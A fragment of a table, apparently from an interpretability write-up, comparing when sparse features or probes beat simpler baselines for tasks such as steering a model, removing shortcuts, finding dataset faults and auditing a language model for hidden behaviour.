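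| Steer a model towards a named behaviour | Yes | A prompt, then fine-tuning | Rarely, and only with labelled data to choose the feature |
| Remove a shortcut | Yes | Delete the cue from the inputs, or reweight the exceptions | When the data contain no exceptions and nobody can easily delete the cue |
| See what a classifier relies on | No | Read its mistakes | When a sparse decision layer keeps enough accuracy, since it is cheap to fit |
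| Find faults in a labelled dataset | No | Read the top examples of a dense probe | When there may be several faults and one probe would show only the largest |
| Compare two small collections of text | No | Ask a language model | Rarely |
| Find what predicts an outcome in thousands of texts | No | Ask a language model for ideas based on a sample | Often, especially when the analyst will reuse the features |
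| Find hidden behaviour in a language model | No | Varied prompts, text completion and reading transcripts | When there is an earlier version of the model, or pairs of good and bad answers, to rank features by |
| Trace how a model produces an answer | Partly | The MLP neurons with the largest effects | When those neurons are too mixed to interpret |
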